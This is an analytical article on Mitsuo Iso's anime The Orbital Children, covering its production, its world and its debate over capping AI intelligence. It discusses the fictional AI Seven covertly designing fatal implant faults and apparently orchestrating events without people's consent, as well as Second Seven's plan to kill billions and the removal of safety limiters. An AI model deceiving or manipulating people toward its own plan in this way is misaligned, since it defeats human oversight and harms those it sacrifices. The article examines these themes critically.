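# The Orbital Children and its superintelligent AI, Seven

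## The series, its world and the history of Seven

*The Orbital Children* (in Japanese *Chikyūgai Shōnen Shōjo*, "extraterrestrial boys and girls") is a science fiction anime that Mitsuo Iso wrote and directed. Netflix released it worldwide as six episodes on 28 January 2022. In Japan it also ran in cinemas as two films, which opened on 28 January and 11 February. It runs for a little over three hours in total.

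The story follows five children on a damaged space station in 2045. Their troubles go back to Seven, an artificial intelligence that outgrew human control and was destroyed about ten years earlier. Seven left behind medical implants that nobody can repair and a mass of cryptic data that some people read as prophecy. Much of the characters' disagreement is over whether people should cap the intelligence of a machine smarter than they are, do what it tells them, or teach it.

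### Iso and the making of the series

Iso made his name as an animator. He began on the *Gundam* robot series and later worked on *The End of Evangelion* (1997). *The Orbital Children Ending Explained* (Dupree and Jing, 2022) singles out his part in one of the film's battle scenes as among the most iconic in anime. Before *The Orbital Children*, he had directed only one series of his own, *Den-noh Coil* (2007). Its heroes are schoolchildren whose augmented-reality glasses overlay virtual objects on their city's streets, which they explore with virtual pets and illegal software. Ogiue Maniax's *Not a Circle, but a Sphere of ’Em* treats the new series as a spiritual successor, built around a "rogue" AI and a failed attempt to settle space instead of augmented reality. The children in the new series also use illegal software.

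The project dates from 2014, after Iso had seen the film *Gravity* and concluded that a story in space no longer had to be science fiction. In his first plot, a comet strikes the Earth and the only survivors are fifty children on a school trip to a space station, who later settle on the Moon. He came to regard this as a story for the previous century. In interviews around the release, he said that writers had already produced many dystopias and that it was time for somebody to create a bright future. He kept the comet and the stranded children in the script but made the catastrophe one that the characters could prevent. Because Iso wanted a hopeful outcome on principle, the happy ending is not in itself an argument for whichever view of AI prevails.

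Iso put children at the centre partly because of how he expected space travel and technology to change. Space anime used to be about researchers and soldiers, he said in a Netflix interview reported by the entertainment site We Got This Covered, but once space becomes commercial, "normal people like families and kids will go". He also expected children to use new products, including AI, in ways that would confound adults. Lost in Anime's *Chikyuugai Shounen Shoujo 06 End and Series Review* (2022) recalls another interview in which Iso called fiction itself a "cradle". The series uses the word throughout for any protective setting that a child, a species or an AI must be able to leave. It probably comes from the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who called the Earth the cradle of humanity and added that nobody can live in a cradle forever.

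The series took eight years to make. The announcement named SIGNAL.MD as the animation studio, as Pineda (2018) reported in *Dennō Coil's Mitsuo Iso Directs Original 'Chikyūgai Shōnen Shōjo' Anime*. SIGNAL.MD suspended the work, and Fuminori Honda, who had left the company, went into personal debt to found the studio Production +h, which finished it. Original stories for young viewers are hard to finance in Japan, so the producer Tomohiko Iwase of Avex Pictures aimed this one at the world market. The director, Mitsuo Iso, had wanted a full television series but could not find the money, according to Lost in Anime. The script went through about a hundred drafts, and he still had to compress six hours of material into three, with some of the heaviest cuts near the end.

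### The world of 2045

Anshin, whose name means "relief" or "safety", is a space hotel orbiting 350 km above the Earth and the first station to admit minors. Japanese engineers built it, but they had design and funding problems and lost control of it to Deegle, an American internet company with a name and logo much like Google's. The station rotates, so gravity feels stronger farther from the axis. Its modules reproduce the gravity of the Moon, Mars and the Earth, so children from the Moon can train there for life on Earth.

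The station is also half finished. Dupree and Thomas (2022) note in *The Deep Themes of Orbital Children* that the emergency shelters lack their spacesuits and that workers have blocked escape passages with building supplies. The station's original chief designer, an old man with dementia, lost that job when Deegle took over and now walks around in the rabbit mascot costume. These details matter later because several of the dangers the children face come from ordinary cost-cutting rather than AI.

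AI is part of daily life. A limited AI called Twelve runs the station. People wear "Smarts", thin computers that turn the palm of the hand into a touchscreen, and each of the children has a personal drone with its own AI. Suspects under arrest have a right to an AI lawyer. UN2.1, the successor to the United Nations, polices all this. It grew out of an effort in the 2020s to use AI to tackle crises such as climate change, and it has its own nuclear weapons.

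The plot depends on comet mining. Companies bring comets close to the Earth and sell their water and carbon. A probe sprays self-replicating nanomachines over the comet's surface, where they assemble themselves into a thin film of computing circuits and engines that use the comet's water as propellant. Normally the film steers the comet to a point near the Moon where the pulls of the Moon and the Earth balance, and mining can begin. Anyone who takes over the film controls a very large computer and can steer the comet into the Earth.

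The main character is Toya Sagami, a 14-year-old hacker, the last child born on the Moon, who lives on Anshin with his uncle, the station's mayor, and despises people from Earth. Konoha Nanase, also 14 and also born on the Moon, is his childhood friend, frailer than he is and oddly calm about the prospect of dying. Three visitors arrive from Earth on a trip that Deegle has sponsored. Taiyo Tsukuba, 14, is polite, strict and secretly a junior agent of UN2.1. Mina Misasa, 14, livestreams everything she does and wants 100 million followers. Her brother Hiroshi Tanegashima, 12, whom the English version calls Doc, loves space and hero-worships Toya. Their minder is Nasa Houston, a 21-year-old nurse who dislikes children and reads Seven's cryptic data as a hobby. (English-language accounts sometimes swap the two older boys. Toya is the one from the Moon.)

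Toya and Taiyo are enemies from the start because of AI. Toya has been tampering with the legally required intelligence limiter on his drone Dakky, and Taiyo has come to stop him. Toya hopes to make Dakky as intelligent as Seven was, so that it can work out how to repair the implants in his own head and Konoha's.

### Seven's rise and destruction

Seven was an AI on the Moon, and for some years it was very successful. It invented devices known in the story as Seven Technologies, many of which helped people a great deal. It could design things that human engineers could use but not fully understand, and this seemed harmless while the devices worked.

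In 2034 Seven's intelligence began to climb steeply, starting the last phase of its existence, called the Lunatic Seven incident. The plot notes in *The Orbital Children* on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, mention no apparent cause for the rise. Seven kept inventing at great speed, but its behaviour became unstable, and the entry *Orbital Children, The* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes a level of intelligence that Seven itself could not handle. Its newer products killed thousands of people. As far as the public in the story knows, the deaths were accidents, but the details remain secret, so it is unclear whether Seven meant any harm. During the same phase Seven also released the Seven Poem, a mass of equations and sentences that most people take for nonsense.

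Seven did not survive the incident. In most accounts, people shut it down for good, and Lost in Anime uses the word "euthanised". Dupree and Jing instead attribute its end to the chaos of the incident, which they say also destroyed the Moon colony around it. In both versions, UN2.1 made intelligence limiters compulsory only after Seven was gone. The limiters apply to later AIs, such as Twelve and the children's drones. The AI that the children confront in 2045 is a successor, Second Seven, which the hacker and terrorist group John Doe has built on a comet. The original Seven was not restrained and did not later break free.

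### The implants

Fifteen children were born on the Moon before the authorities banned births there in 2031. Infants could not develop properly in such weak gravity, and ten of the fifteen died by the age of three. The other five received brain implants, designed by Seven, that regulated their hormones and supported their nervous systems and circulation as they grew. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, TV Tropes and Lost in Anime all report the ten deaths and the survivors' implants.

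By 2045 only Toya and Konoha are alive, so the other three of the five have died. They seem to have died in puberty, when their implants partly dissolved and turned toxic. This fits the dates, because Toya was the last of the fifteen to be born and the other carriers would have reached puberty before him. These three deaths are less well documented. English-language summaries tend to pass over them, and some leave the impression that all thirteen children died in infancy.

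The implant should break down completely into water and nitrogen during puberty, when the body no longer needs it. In practice it breaks down only in part, and what remains in the brain may kill the carrier. Konoha's is in worse condition than Toya's. Doctors cannot repair or remove the implants because only Seven, which designed them, understood the technology. The manufacturer has gone bankrupt, so the two cannot claim compensation. Toya's hostility to the limiters owes much to adolescent bravado, but also to his belief that people on Earth destroyed the one mind that could have saved Konoha and then made it a crime to build another.

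Late in the series, the fault turns out to be deliberate. Seven designed the implants to persist because an implant that is still in place lets its carrier communicate directly with Second Seven. The whale song that Konoha has been hearing in space is Second Seven trying to reach her. Once she and Toya have made contact, their implants dissolve, as they should have done years earlier. But if Seven intended the fault, and the other three children with implants did die of it, then Seven's plan killed them, and this should be considered when characters later speak of its wisdom.

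### The plot in outline

Fragments of a comet hit Anshin soon after the visitors arrive and cut off the children and Nasa from most of the crew. As they move through the failing station, circuits in Seven's forbidden pattern spread across it and absorb Twelve. The circuits come from the comet, where Second Seven is now running, and the comet is heading for Earth. UN2.1 fires a nuclear weapon at the comet, but Second Seven disarms it. Nasa then reveals that she belongs to John Doe, whose members believe that the Seven Poem requires the death of more than a third of humanity. Toya and Taiyo, who have merged their two drones into one, remove its last limiter so that it can speak with Second Seven. Nasa fights them, loses, and ejects herself into space. The group reaches Second Seven through Konoha's implant, finds that it knows only what John Doe chose to feed it, and gives it access to the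 whole internet. Second Seven changes the comet's course. Konoha's heart stops during the contact, and Toya follows her into the AI's mind through his own implant and persuades her to live. The others revive them both and escape with them in a detachable module, while Anshin burns up and the comet disintegrates in the atmosphere, cooling Earth by about one degree. Six months later, a new body, UN3.0, has replaced UN2.1, and the limiter laws are gone. Mina's livestream of the disaster has made her world-famous and prompted many people to emigrate into space. Forecasters expect more than a third of humanity to leave Earth within fifty years. The friends suspect that Seven planned all of it and that the Poem was about emigration from the beginning. Then they receive a message from Second Seven, sent from somewhere in deep space, and Toya wants to set off at once.

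## The case for limiting AI and the case against it

Toya and Taiyo first argue over Dakky's limiters as a legal matter, and the argument becomes urgent once an AI without limiters attacks the station.

### What a limiter does

UN2.1 introduced the limiters because it feared another Lunatic Seven incident, and it believes people should control how intelligent AI becomes. There are reportedly 26 limiters, and removing one without authorisation is illegal. They can be removed separately, since the plot later depends on the removal of the last one.

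An AI designed the limits that UN2.1 places on other AIs, presumably because the work was too hard for human engineers. If so, the officials who enforce the limits may not be able to check them fully. UN2.1 would then be open to the same complaint it made about Seven, that nobody understood the AI's designs.

A limiter caps how intelligent an AI can become but doesn't change its aims. If an AI has a harmful aim, a low cap makes it worse at pursuing that aim and easier to stop. A cap appeals to regulators because it works even when nobody knows the AI's aims, and nobody could say what Seven's had been. But it also limits whatever good the AI might have done.

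Removing the cap does not give an AI good aims. In the last episode, Toya begs the now unrestricted Second Seven for a way to save Konoha's life, and it replies that this is "not important". Lost in Anime considers this the critical moment of the finale. Although Second Seven is far more intelligent than anyone on the station, it still has to learn why Konoha's death should matter.

### Taiyo's case

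Taiyo describes himself as a black-and-white person. Lost in Anime's *Chikyuugai Shounen Shoujo*, a review of episodes 3 and 4, presents him and Toya as the story's philosophical opposites, who disagree most about Seven. Taiyo sees Seven as a rogue AI that people had to put down to save humanity. He also blames Seven for Toya's illness, while Toya blames the people who put Seven down.

He has good reasons for his view. Thousands of people died, and because Seven's intelligence rose for no apparent reason, nobody could have predicted which AI would do the same next, or when. Engineers did not fully understand Seven's designs, so they could not inspect the new ones for danger. If this is right, a regulator who waits for signs of trouble will act too late, and a cap on every AI, including those in toy drones, is less absurd than it first looks. Toya is trying to turn one of those drones into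 another Seven. The next failure could also be worse than the last, because by 2045 AI steers comets past the Earth.

The best evidence for Taiyo's view is that Seven planted the fault in the implants on purpose, and for more than ten years everyone thought it was a defect. Taiyo does not know this when he makes his argument, but it shows clearly why people should be wary of technology that only its designer understands.

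Dupree and Thomas note that people on Earth treat tampering with the limiters as taboo. Taiyo's job is to enforce that taboo. He is a white-hat hacker, someone who uses hacking skills to protect systems, and he intends to arrest Toya. Himmelheber, in *The Orbital Children Revives a Lost Love for Space Anime*, values him as the character who could check Toya "because nobody else was going to". That seems fair, since the uncle who runs the station supervises Toya, yet Toya has been working on Dakky anyway.

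But UN2.1 is enforcing the law against the smaller threat. Its agent, Taiyo, is pursuing a young hobbyist who brags about what he is doing, and has missed John Doe, a hidden organisation that is putting a copy of Seven on a comet and has a member working as a nurse on the same station.

### Toya's case

Toya's case against limiting AI starts with Seven's implants, which saved his life and Konoha's. Now they may kill them both, and the law forbids him to build another AI that could repair the implants.

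This is a serious objection to the limiters. The cap lowers the risk for everybody, but much of the harm it does falls on two teenagers who had nothing to do with the Lunatic Seven incident, and UN2.1 offers them nothing in exchange. The law bans only unauthorised removal, so a licensed and supervised search for a cure would presumably have been legal, and it would have answered most of Toya's complaint. Nobody in the story seems to propose one. Ross Locksley, reviewing the series for UK Anime Network in 2025, finds Toya's cynicism about the Earth "not without merit", and on this point it is hard to disagree.

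Toya, however, is a poor advocate for his own cause. Dupree and Jing point out that besides wanting a cure, he fantasises about turning the unlocked AI on the people of Earth, and Mina posts videos in which he argues for getting rid of more than a third of humanity. He has no plan for controlling Dakky once it is as intelligent as Seven. Dupree and Thomas read him as willing to risk another lunatic AI, and so endanger everyone else, to save Konoha. The law against removing limiters exists to stop people like him, and it would make little sense to exempt him because his need was real.

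Toya's hatred of Earth fades during the disaster. Lost in Anime attributes that hatred to inexperience, because he had met hardly anyone from Earth and thought of its people only as a mass. Once he knows three of them, he no longer wants their planet destroyed, but his opinion of the limiters does not change.

Konoha also argues that people are "not supposed to suppress a child's mind", a line that Himmelheber takes as the theme of the whole series. As an argument against the limiters, this depends on how closely an AI resembles a child. Parents can expect a child to end up roughly as intelligent as they are, but Seven became far more intelligent than the people who built it, which is what worries UN2.1.

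### From the fall of Twelve to the last limiter

Toya and Taiyo learn to rely on each other before they agree about anything. When Konoha's heart stops in the thin air of the damaged station, they revive her together. Later the group has to cross a narrow walkway outside the hull without enough proper spacesuits, so the two boys wear cheap emergency suits not meant for this use. Taiyo falls off the walkway, and Toya pulls him back by a tether. By episode 4 Taiyo has good reason to trust Toya, though not yet to trust Dakky.

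Toya uses his illegal skills to hack into the station's separate systems, restart them and restore communications. With Dakky's help he then restarts Twelve, because only Twelve can open the bulkhead to the control room. Twelve opens it and Mina runs through. The circuits spreading from the comet then begin to absorb Twelve, and the bulkhead shuts behind Mina, trapping her with little oxygen.

Taiyo agrees to let Dakky off its limiters on one condition, which is that Dakky must merge with his own drone, Bright. The result is a single robot called Dark-Bright with a shared intelligence. It destroys the micromachines that have invaded the station's systems, and Twelve reopens the bulkhead before it fails. (Twelve returns in the finale, merged with Second Seven and acting as its interpreter.)

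With this condition, Taiyo gives up the cap that would keep Dakky weak and instead ties it to an AI whose conduct he trusts. This may not add much safety, because Bright can no longer watch Dakky from outside and raise the alarm. The two are now one mind, and if that mind went wrong, Bright would go wrong with it. The merger helps only if Bright's respect for the rules survives it. A simpler and perhaps more valuable safeguard is that the drone now belongs to two people who disagree, and the last limiter stays on until Taiyo consents.

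Meanwhile, the crew has heard that a UN2.1 rescue ship is coming, but it turns out to be an attack ship. According to TV Tropes, UN2.1 sent it to contain the micromachines because their circuits match the forbidden pattern associated with Seven. UN2.1 then launches a nuclear weapon at the comet. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics, endangering the station and even the attack ship itself.

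The weapon never goes off, and accounts differ on why. According to TV Tropes, Second Seven disables it from the comet, while Lost in Anime credits Nasa. The first account is better supported. If it is correct, force failed because UN2.1 used it against a machine that could already take control of its weapons, as Taiyo's side had feared, whereas if Nasa stopped the weapon, the cause was ordinary sabotage.

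In episode 5, the children try to contact Second Seven, but Nasa beats back Dark-Bright and destroys the antenna they need. Taiyo then allows the last limiter to be removed, and Dark-Bright traps Nasa in a compartment and uses Konoha's implant to reach the comet instead. Taiyo, a junior UN2.1 agent, came to the station to prevent such a removal, and it is not obvious that he has the authority to approve it. He does so because nothing else is left to try, which is a weaker reason than being persuaded that the limiters were wrong all along.

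### How well each case survives the crisis

The attack exposes a weakness in UN2.1's policy, since limiters restrain only the AIs of people who obey the law. Second Seven has no limiters, and within one episode it absorbs Twelve, which has them. TV Tropes notes that some of the story's main problems can be solved only by removing the limits.

This does not establish that the limiters caused Twelve's defeat. Nobody tries the fight with an unlimited Twelve. When Twelve loses, it has only just restarted on a wrecked station, while its opponent can compute with the surface of a comet. Dark-Bright never overpowers Second Seven either. It clears away some micromachines, after which the circuits evolve, and it captures one nurse, whose gun turns out to be fake. By removing the last limiter, the children gain the chance to talk to Second Seven, but this also depends on an implant that Seven designed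 for the purpose.

Taiyo's side can also reply that there would have been no attack if everyone had obeyed the law. The comet threatens the Earth because John Doe built the kind of AI that the law forbids. A disaster caused by breaking a rule is usually a reason to enforce the rule better.

If its limiters fail, UN2.1 has only a bomb to fall back on. Lost in Anime's *Chikyuugai Shounen Shoujo* (2022), on episode 5, calls it an "anti-science global bureaucracy", and the site's earlier review adds "heartless". "Heartless" is partly fair, since UN2.1 is prepared to endanger everyone on the station, though many governments would do the same with a comet heading for the Earth. "Anti-science" is harder to accept, because UN2.1 began as an attempt to use AI against climate change. UN2.1's mistake is narrower. It made every lawful AI weaker than Seven and kept no stronger one under supervision for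 an emergency it had been expecting for ten years.

Some of the support for Toya's position comes from how Iso set up the plot. By the time Taiyo gives way, Twelve has fallen, the weapon has failed and the antenna has broken, so no alternative is left. The freed AI, Dark-Bright, is also entirely reliable and never wants anything that its owners do not want. It steers the station into the comet and burns up with both, so nobody has to decide what to do with an unlimited drone once the danger has passed. Seven was helpful for years before its intelligence began to climb, but Dark-Bright is free for only part of one emergency, which is far too short a time to tell whether it was safe.

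Toya's original plan never gets a proper test either. Dakky does not find a cure, and the implants dissolve only after the contact with Second Seven. Toya was right that the answer lay with an intelligence above the legal cap. But he needed one because an earlier one had deliberately harmed him, which supports Taiyo's argument as much as his own.

Repealing the limiter laws six months later is a large step to take based on one drone that behaved well while two owners watched, and the story describes no safeguard to replace them. Taiyo seems more cautious than the people who repealed the laws. Dupree and Thomas report that, while others prepare to leave for space, he says he will stay on Earth to maintain the cradle.

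## The Seven Poem and the people who obey it

UN2.1 responded to the Lunatic Seven incident by capping the intelligence of every later AI. John Doe believed instead that people should do what Seven told them to, and found those instructions in the Seven Poem.

### The Poem and its best-known line

The Seven Poem is a poem only in that it is cryptic. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, people have decoded part of it, including the sentence that drives the second half of the plot: "36.79% of all human beings must be eliminated immediately". Its few serious readers, who range from hobbyists to cults and terrorists, believe it describes the whole future up to a certain point.

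Lost in Anime gives the figure as 36.9% rather than 36.79%, which would mean about ten million more deaths in a world of 9.5 billion people. The correct figure matches 1/e to four decimal places (0.3679), where e is the base of natural logarithms, roughly 2.718. Iso does not appear to have confirmed a link, and 1/e turns up in many places, from radioactive decay to card shuffling, so the match alone does not show that he intended one.

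Iso gave an interview in January 2022 to Mu Plus, the website of a Japanese occult magazine. The interview's headline included the words "prophecy" and "conspiracy" and the question of whether the occult could become humanity's hope. The answer in the series is mixed, because the Seven Poem inspires both an attempt at mass murder and, as the characters later read it, a migration that may save the Earth.

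### John Doe's case for obeying Seven

John Doe is an international group that operates over the internet, and its members wear what look like Guy Fawkes masks. Dupree and Jing describe it as close to a religious sect and say it has spent years working on the Poem.

The group argues that overpopulation is destroying the environment, that the collapse will kill everybody, and that only a 36.79% fall in population can prevent it. If that is true, the victims would have died anyway, and killing them early saves everyone else. Ordinary people cannot check the figure, but Seven was far more intelligent than they are, and the group believes it has been right about so much that people should trust it on this too.

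The group John Doe hijacks a mining comet, loads a backup copy of Seven onto the film of circuits that covers it, and aims the comet at the Earth. According to Dupree and Jing, the group's members learned from the Poem that Seven had prepared for its own return years in advance, and they think they are finishing Seven's work.

The argument is weak even if the environment is collapsing. The real United Nations projects a world population of roughly 9.5 billion in 2045, and 36.79% of that is about 3.5 billion. Killing that many would leave 6 billion, the population in 1999, when the climate was already warming. On the UN's figures, the population takes less than fifty years to grow from 6 billion to 9.5 billion. The comet would therefore delay the problem by only a few decades unless the survivors lived very differently, and if people can learn to live differently, it is not clear why anyone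 has to die first. Failed harvests would also go on killing people long after the impact, and it is hard to see how anyone could stop the toll at 36.79%.

John Doe's trust in the Poem is also questionable because it relies on the reputation Seven earned with its earlier inventions. Seven produced the Poem in its last phase, when it was unstable and its newer products were killing people. Second Seven's support for the plan adds little, since John Doe decided what it was allowed to know.

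### Nasa Houston

Nasa's interest in the Poem looks like a harmless hobby until episode 4. Then John Doe claims responsibility for the disaster, UN2.1's weapon fails, and Nasa reveals that she is a member of the group. Her name is an alias, and she took the nursing job to make sure Seven's return happened as predicted in the Poem.

Nasa also explains why people should obey a machine, in a speech that a viewer called sonicsenryaku paraphrases in a comment on Lost in Anime's review of the finale. She argues that human intelligence is defective because it cannot answer questions such as what existed before the universe. People compensated by creating infallible gods with the right to judge them. Science then let people try to manage without gods, but the results were partly splendid and partly disastrous, so they turned to AI as a new all-knowing authority. The series foreshadows this argument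 early on, when Toya asks his uncle whether God exists in space. Dupree and Thomas remark that the real answer turns out to be that humans will make a new one.

This may explain why people want an infallible guide, but it does not show that they have found one. It is also self-defeating, because if human intelligence is too defective to settle such questions, it is presumably too defective to decide which machine deserves obedience or to decode that machine's most obscure work. John Doe's members are human, and they got the order to kill by decoding the poem themselves.

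Nasa is also a fatalist. She thinks the Poem describes a future that nobody can change and that resisting it would be, in Dupree and Thomas's words, "tampering with God's design". Yet to help bring that future about, she works under a false name, fights the children and wrecks their antenna, none of which should be necessary if the comet is bound to hit the Earth. She could reply that her actions are part of the fixed future. That reply is consistent, but it would be equally true if she had helped the children, so it gives her no reason to take one side over the other.

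Dupree and Jing explain that Seven became superintelligent by connecting with countless parallel versions of herself across all possible timelines. This also counts against the Poem, because if many futures are possible, it cannot be a record of the only one.

Nasa does not intend to kill anyone on the station. Lost in Anime rightly refuses to count this in her favour, because she is trying to cause billions of deaths, and calls her reading of the prophecy "irreparably and indefensibly warped". She makes an exception for the people she knows without changing the plan, which also shows how much her position depends on not knowing the people who would die. She taunts Toya by pointing out that he used to say the same things, but he stopped once he knew a few people from Earth.

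When Dark-Bright traps Nasa in a compartment, she opens the airlock and the escaping air carries her into space. Although Nasa is a fatalist, her last words encourage Konoha not to accept the death that fate seems to have assigned to Konoha. Konoha nearly ignores this advice during the contact with Second Seven, when she decides that this is how she is supposed to die. Dupree and Thomas see Konoha's resignation as a parallel to Nasa's, and to the attitude of people who think it is too late to do anything about climate change. Believing in a fixed future, even a short one, is comfortable because it requires nothing of the believer. After Toya persuades her to live, Konoha talks of escaping the cradle of "Fate".

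### Forecast, order or self-fulfilling text

The line about the 36.79% could be a forecast, an order, or a text that comes true because people act on it. John Doe tends not to distinguish between these.

The Seven Poem is wrong as a forecast of mass death, since the comet breaks up and the billions of people expected to die survive. Its wording is strange for a forecast anyway, at least in English, because it uses "must" instead of "will".

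An order cannot turn out to be false as a forecast can, but accurate forecasts do not justify one. A meteorologist who has never missed a storm has no authority to tell a captain to throw passengers overboard. Even if Seven was right that collapse was coming, John Doe would still have to show that no less terrible remedy existed and that it had the right to choose who died, and it shows neither. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction takes the series to mean that "the greater good" cannot justify terrible deeds. Iso probably intends this, but the plot does not test the idea very hard. The diverted comet cools the Earth and gives humanity more time, so nobody has to decide what would be right if the killing were the only way.

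Much of the Poem's apparent success is self-fulfilling. John Doe brings Seven back by uploading it and makes the comet approach by steering it. Anyone who leaves instructions to loyal followers will look like a prophet once the followers carry them out. Predictions about events that believers could not influence would be better evidence of foresight, but the story offers very few.

Dupree and Thomas compare the Poem to the work of Nostradamus, the sixteenth-century French astrologer whose obscure verses readers have been matching to events ever since. A long, cryptic text allows many readings, so a reader who already knows what happened can pick the one that fits and forget the others, and could have done the same if something else had happened. A reading counts as evidence only if it was recorded before the event and someone tracks the misses as well as the hits. Viewers cannot do this for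 the Poem because, as Dupree and Thomas also point out, much of the explanation comes from a single unreliable source.

To its credit, John Doe said in advance what the line meant, though it was mistaken. The heroes come to accept an interpretation that they think of afterwards.

### The second reading of 36.79%

In the final minutes, forecasters predict that 36.79% of humanity will leave the Earth within fifty years, and the friends conclude that the Seven Poem was about emigration.

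On the UN's projection for 2045, this means moving 3.5 billion people, or 70 million a year, which is about 190,000 a day for fifty years. The UN also expects births to exceed deaths by tens of millions a year in the 2040s, so much of the exodus would only offset population growth. This is possible in a story with self-replicating nanomachines, but hardly any of it has happened when the series ends. The Poem matches only an estimate, made after six months of enthusiasm, of what people will do over the next fifty years. Nobody can forecast migration that far ahead to a hundredth of a percentage point, and the Poem itself may have influenced the estimate.

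The Poem's wording also fits the peaceful reading badly. Emigrants are still human beings, emigrating does not eliminate them, and fifty years is not "immediately". Only the number in the original sentence fits. The peaceful reading is just as self-fulfilling as the violent one, because people are emigrating after watching a disaster that John Doe caused by acting on the Poem.

### Whether Seven planned it

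The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that Seven "had clearly planned all this". Dupree and Jing are less certain, but they describe what the plan would have involved. Seven would have arranged the founding of John Doe, Nasa's betrayal and the faulty implants years ahead, all to make Mina a beloved "Space Idol" who would draw people away from Earth. The comet and the terrorists would have been a bluff to give humanity a crisis and a villain. Dupree and Jing call the twist "ludicrous, almost comical", but think it works, partly because it explains Nasa's contradictory behaviour.

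If she was only playing a villain, that could explain some of her behavior, such as carrying a fake gun and using her last words to save a girl's life. The attack on the antenna fits too, since it forced the children to use Konoha's implant, the channel that Seven had built for the purpose. But the same facts fit a sincere believer in mass killing who was squeamish about killing at close quarters, and nothing in the story rules this out.

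The implants are the strongest evidence of a plan, but their deliberate fault shows only that Seven planned the contact. It may not have planned the outcome. Sonicsenryaku, the viewer who paraphrased Nasa's speech, leaves open whether Seven always meant to give humanity a future or decided to because Toya would not give up on Konoha. The second possibility fits the finale better, since the children still have to win over Second Seven, and their arguments would make no difference if the outcome had been settled years before.

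A plan of this kind would also have been extremely dangerous. Suppose it depended on ten independent events, each 90% likely. The chance of all ten happening would be about 35%, and in some of the other cases a comet would hit the Earth. Perhaps Seven could see every timeline and knew that the plan would work, but then it also knew who would die along the way.

Lost in Anime observes that Seven and Second Seven both predicted their own deaths and did nothing to prevent them, though Second Seven's later message suggests that it survived. But accepting one's own death for a cause is different from making that decision for other people, as Seven would have done without asking them. Nasa would have died for a massacre that Seven never intended. Toya and Konoha grew up expecting their implants to kill them, and the other three carriers seem to have died of theirs. Sacrificing some people for the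 benefit of the rest is John Doe's reasoning on a smaller scale. The series condemns that reasoning in Nasa but lets the friends admire it in Seven.

It is also hard to reconcile with Konoha's escape from fate. Lost in Anime argues that to believe in a predetermined future is to reject individuality. That perhaps goes too far, since friends can often predict each other's choices without taking those choices away. But Seven would have done more than predict, since it put a device in Konoha's head when she was an infant and arranged the emergency in which she would need it.

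Even if Seven was wise and kind, that would not mean the people who obeyed it were right to do so. According to the friends' theory, John Doe completely misunderstood the Poem, and the peaceful outcome depended on five children who refused to follow it. If they had followed the Poem's apparent instructions, the comet would have hit the Earth.

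## How Second Seven changes its mind, and whether the argument holds

Second Seven has no intelligence limiter, but John Doe restricted it by choosing what it could learn. When the children discover this, they decide to teach it.

### The lesson

The group John Doe gave Second Seven only a small selection of sources. Dupree and Thomas think this explains why the AI was willing to kill, because the group never gave it a way to relate individual people to the species. Second Seven treats "humans" and "humanity" as separate things, and Lost in Anime takes the AI's overriding aim to be the welfare of humanity. If individual people matter only as part of a total, losing a third of them seems a small sacrifice to save the species.

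Once the children reach Second Seven through Konoha's implant, she realises that everything the AI knows has passed through John Doe, and she compares it to a child.

The group then argues about whether to connect it to the internet. Most fear that it will judge humanity harshly or absorb hatred and lies. Konoha asks whether a child who sees only what their parents' biases allow will "grow up to be a good person", and whether seeing the world unfiltered would make that child bad. SlashFilm's *The Orbital Children Is A Complex, Thrilling Sci-Fi Adventure* describes the exchange as a defence of the internet as a source of all information, good and bad.

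A fan's 2022 blog post, *The Orbital Children (2022)*, emphasises Toya's part because he is the one who insists on the connection. He has more reason than most to distrust the internet, where strangers have wished him dead and complained about the public money that keeps him alive. Yet he expects Second Seven to find something good beneath this hostility, and he sympathises with a mind that people have held back.

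After the people on the station agree to the connection, Second Seven takes in the internet and changes the comet's course. According to TV Tropes, it becomes more curious and starts to consider individual humans as well as humanity. In *The Orbital Children's Rejection of Ecofascist Ideas*, Henderson (2022) says that the children persuade it to treat individual humans and humanity as one idea, which makes it rethink its plan.

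But caring about individuals would not be enough to rule out the plan. If Second Seven valued every person equally but still believed that everyone would die unless a third died first, the plan would still save more lives. To reject it, Second Seven must either learn that humanity can survive some other way or accept that it must not kill some people to save others. Henderson thinks the heroes hold the second view, but the cooling that the comet brings fits the first just as well.

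### What "frame" means

The characters talk about Second Seven's "frame", meaning the range of facts and beings it considers when making decisions. John Doe gave it a narrow frame, which the internet widens. Iso has linked the word to AI research, where the "frame problem" is a different problem.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program to use formal logic to work out the results of its actions. A programmer can state that painting a block changes its colour, but the program cannot infer from this that the block is still in the same place. The programmer has to add that too, along with everything else that painting doesn't change. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts that might change, this could take up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them too obvious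 for a person to mention.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the problem a broader form in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). He imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. That robot is still proving irrelevant facts, such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, when the bomb goes off. A third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but its bomb goes off while it is still going through thousands of irrelevant ones in order to ignore them. Dennett asks how a mind can know what to ignore without examining it first.

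Second Seven lacks information that John Doe kept from it, and the children solve this by giving it more. Its problem is almost the opposite of the one facing Dennett's robots, which would be worse off with the whole internet to consider.

Iso's "frame" is closer to what philosophers call the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count. Lost in Anime connects it to Japanese social life, where belonging to the same family or company affects even the form of language people use with each other. Toya's frame also widens in this sense when he gets to know the visitors from Earth.

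The word "frame" is ambiguous because it covers both noticing someone and caring about them. According to Lost in Anime, Toya and Konoha are inside Second Seven's frame from the beginning because Seven made their implants, and the original Seven once tried to communicate with them on the Moon. But Second Seven could take Konoha into account without caring whether she lives.

### Konoha's rescue

Konoha's heart stops after Second Seven has agreed to spare the Earth, giving up a plan to kill billions of people. Toya links his implant to hers and begs for a way to save her, but Second Seven still sees no reason to help and tells him that her life is "not important".

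Lost in Anime suggests that Second Seven has adjusted what it knows about humans and humanity but still doesn't understand the value of a single person. TV Tropes offers a slightly kinder explanation, that Seven understands the world only through cause and effect over time and cannot express importance in human language, even when a life is at stake. Twelve, which has merged with Second Seven, also translates Second Seven's thoughts only roughly. So "not important" may be a bad translation, though a better one might not have included an offer of help.

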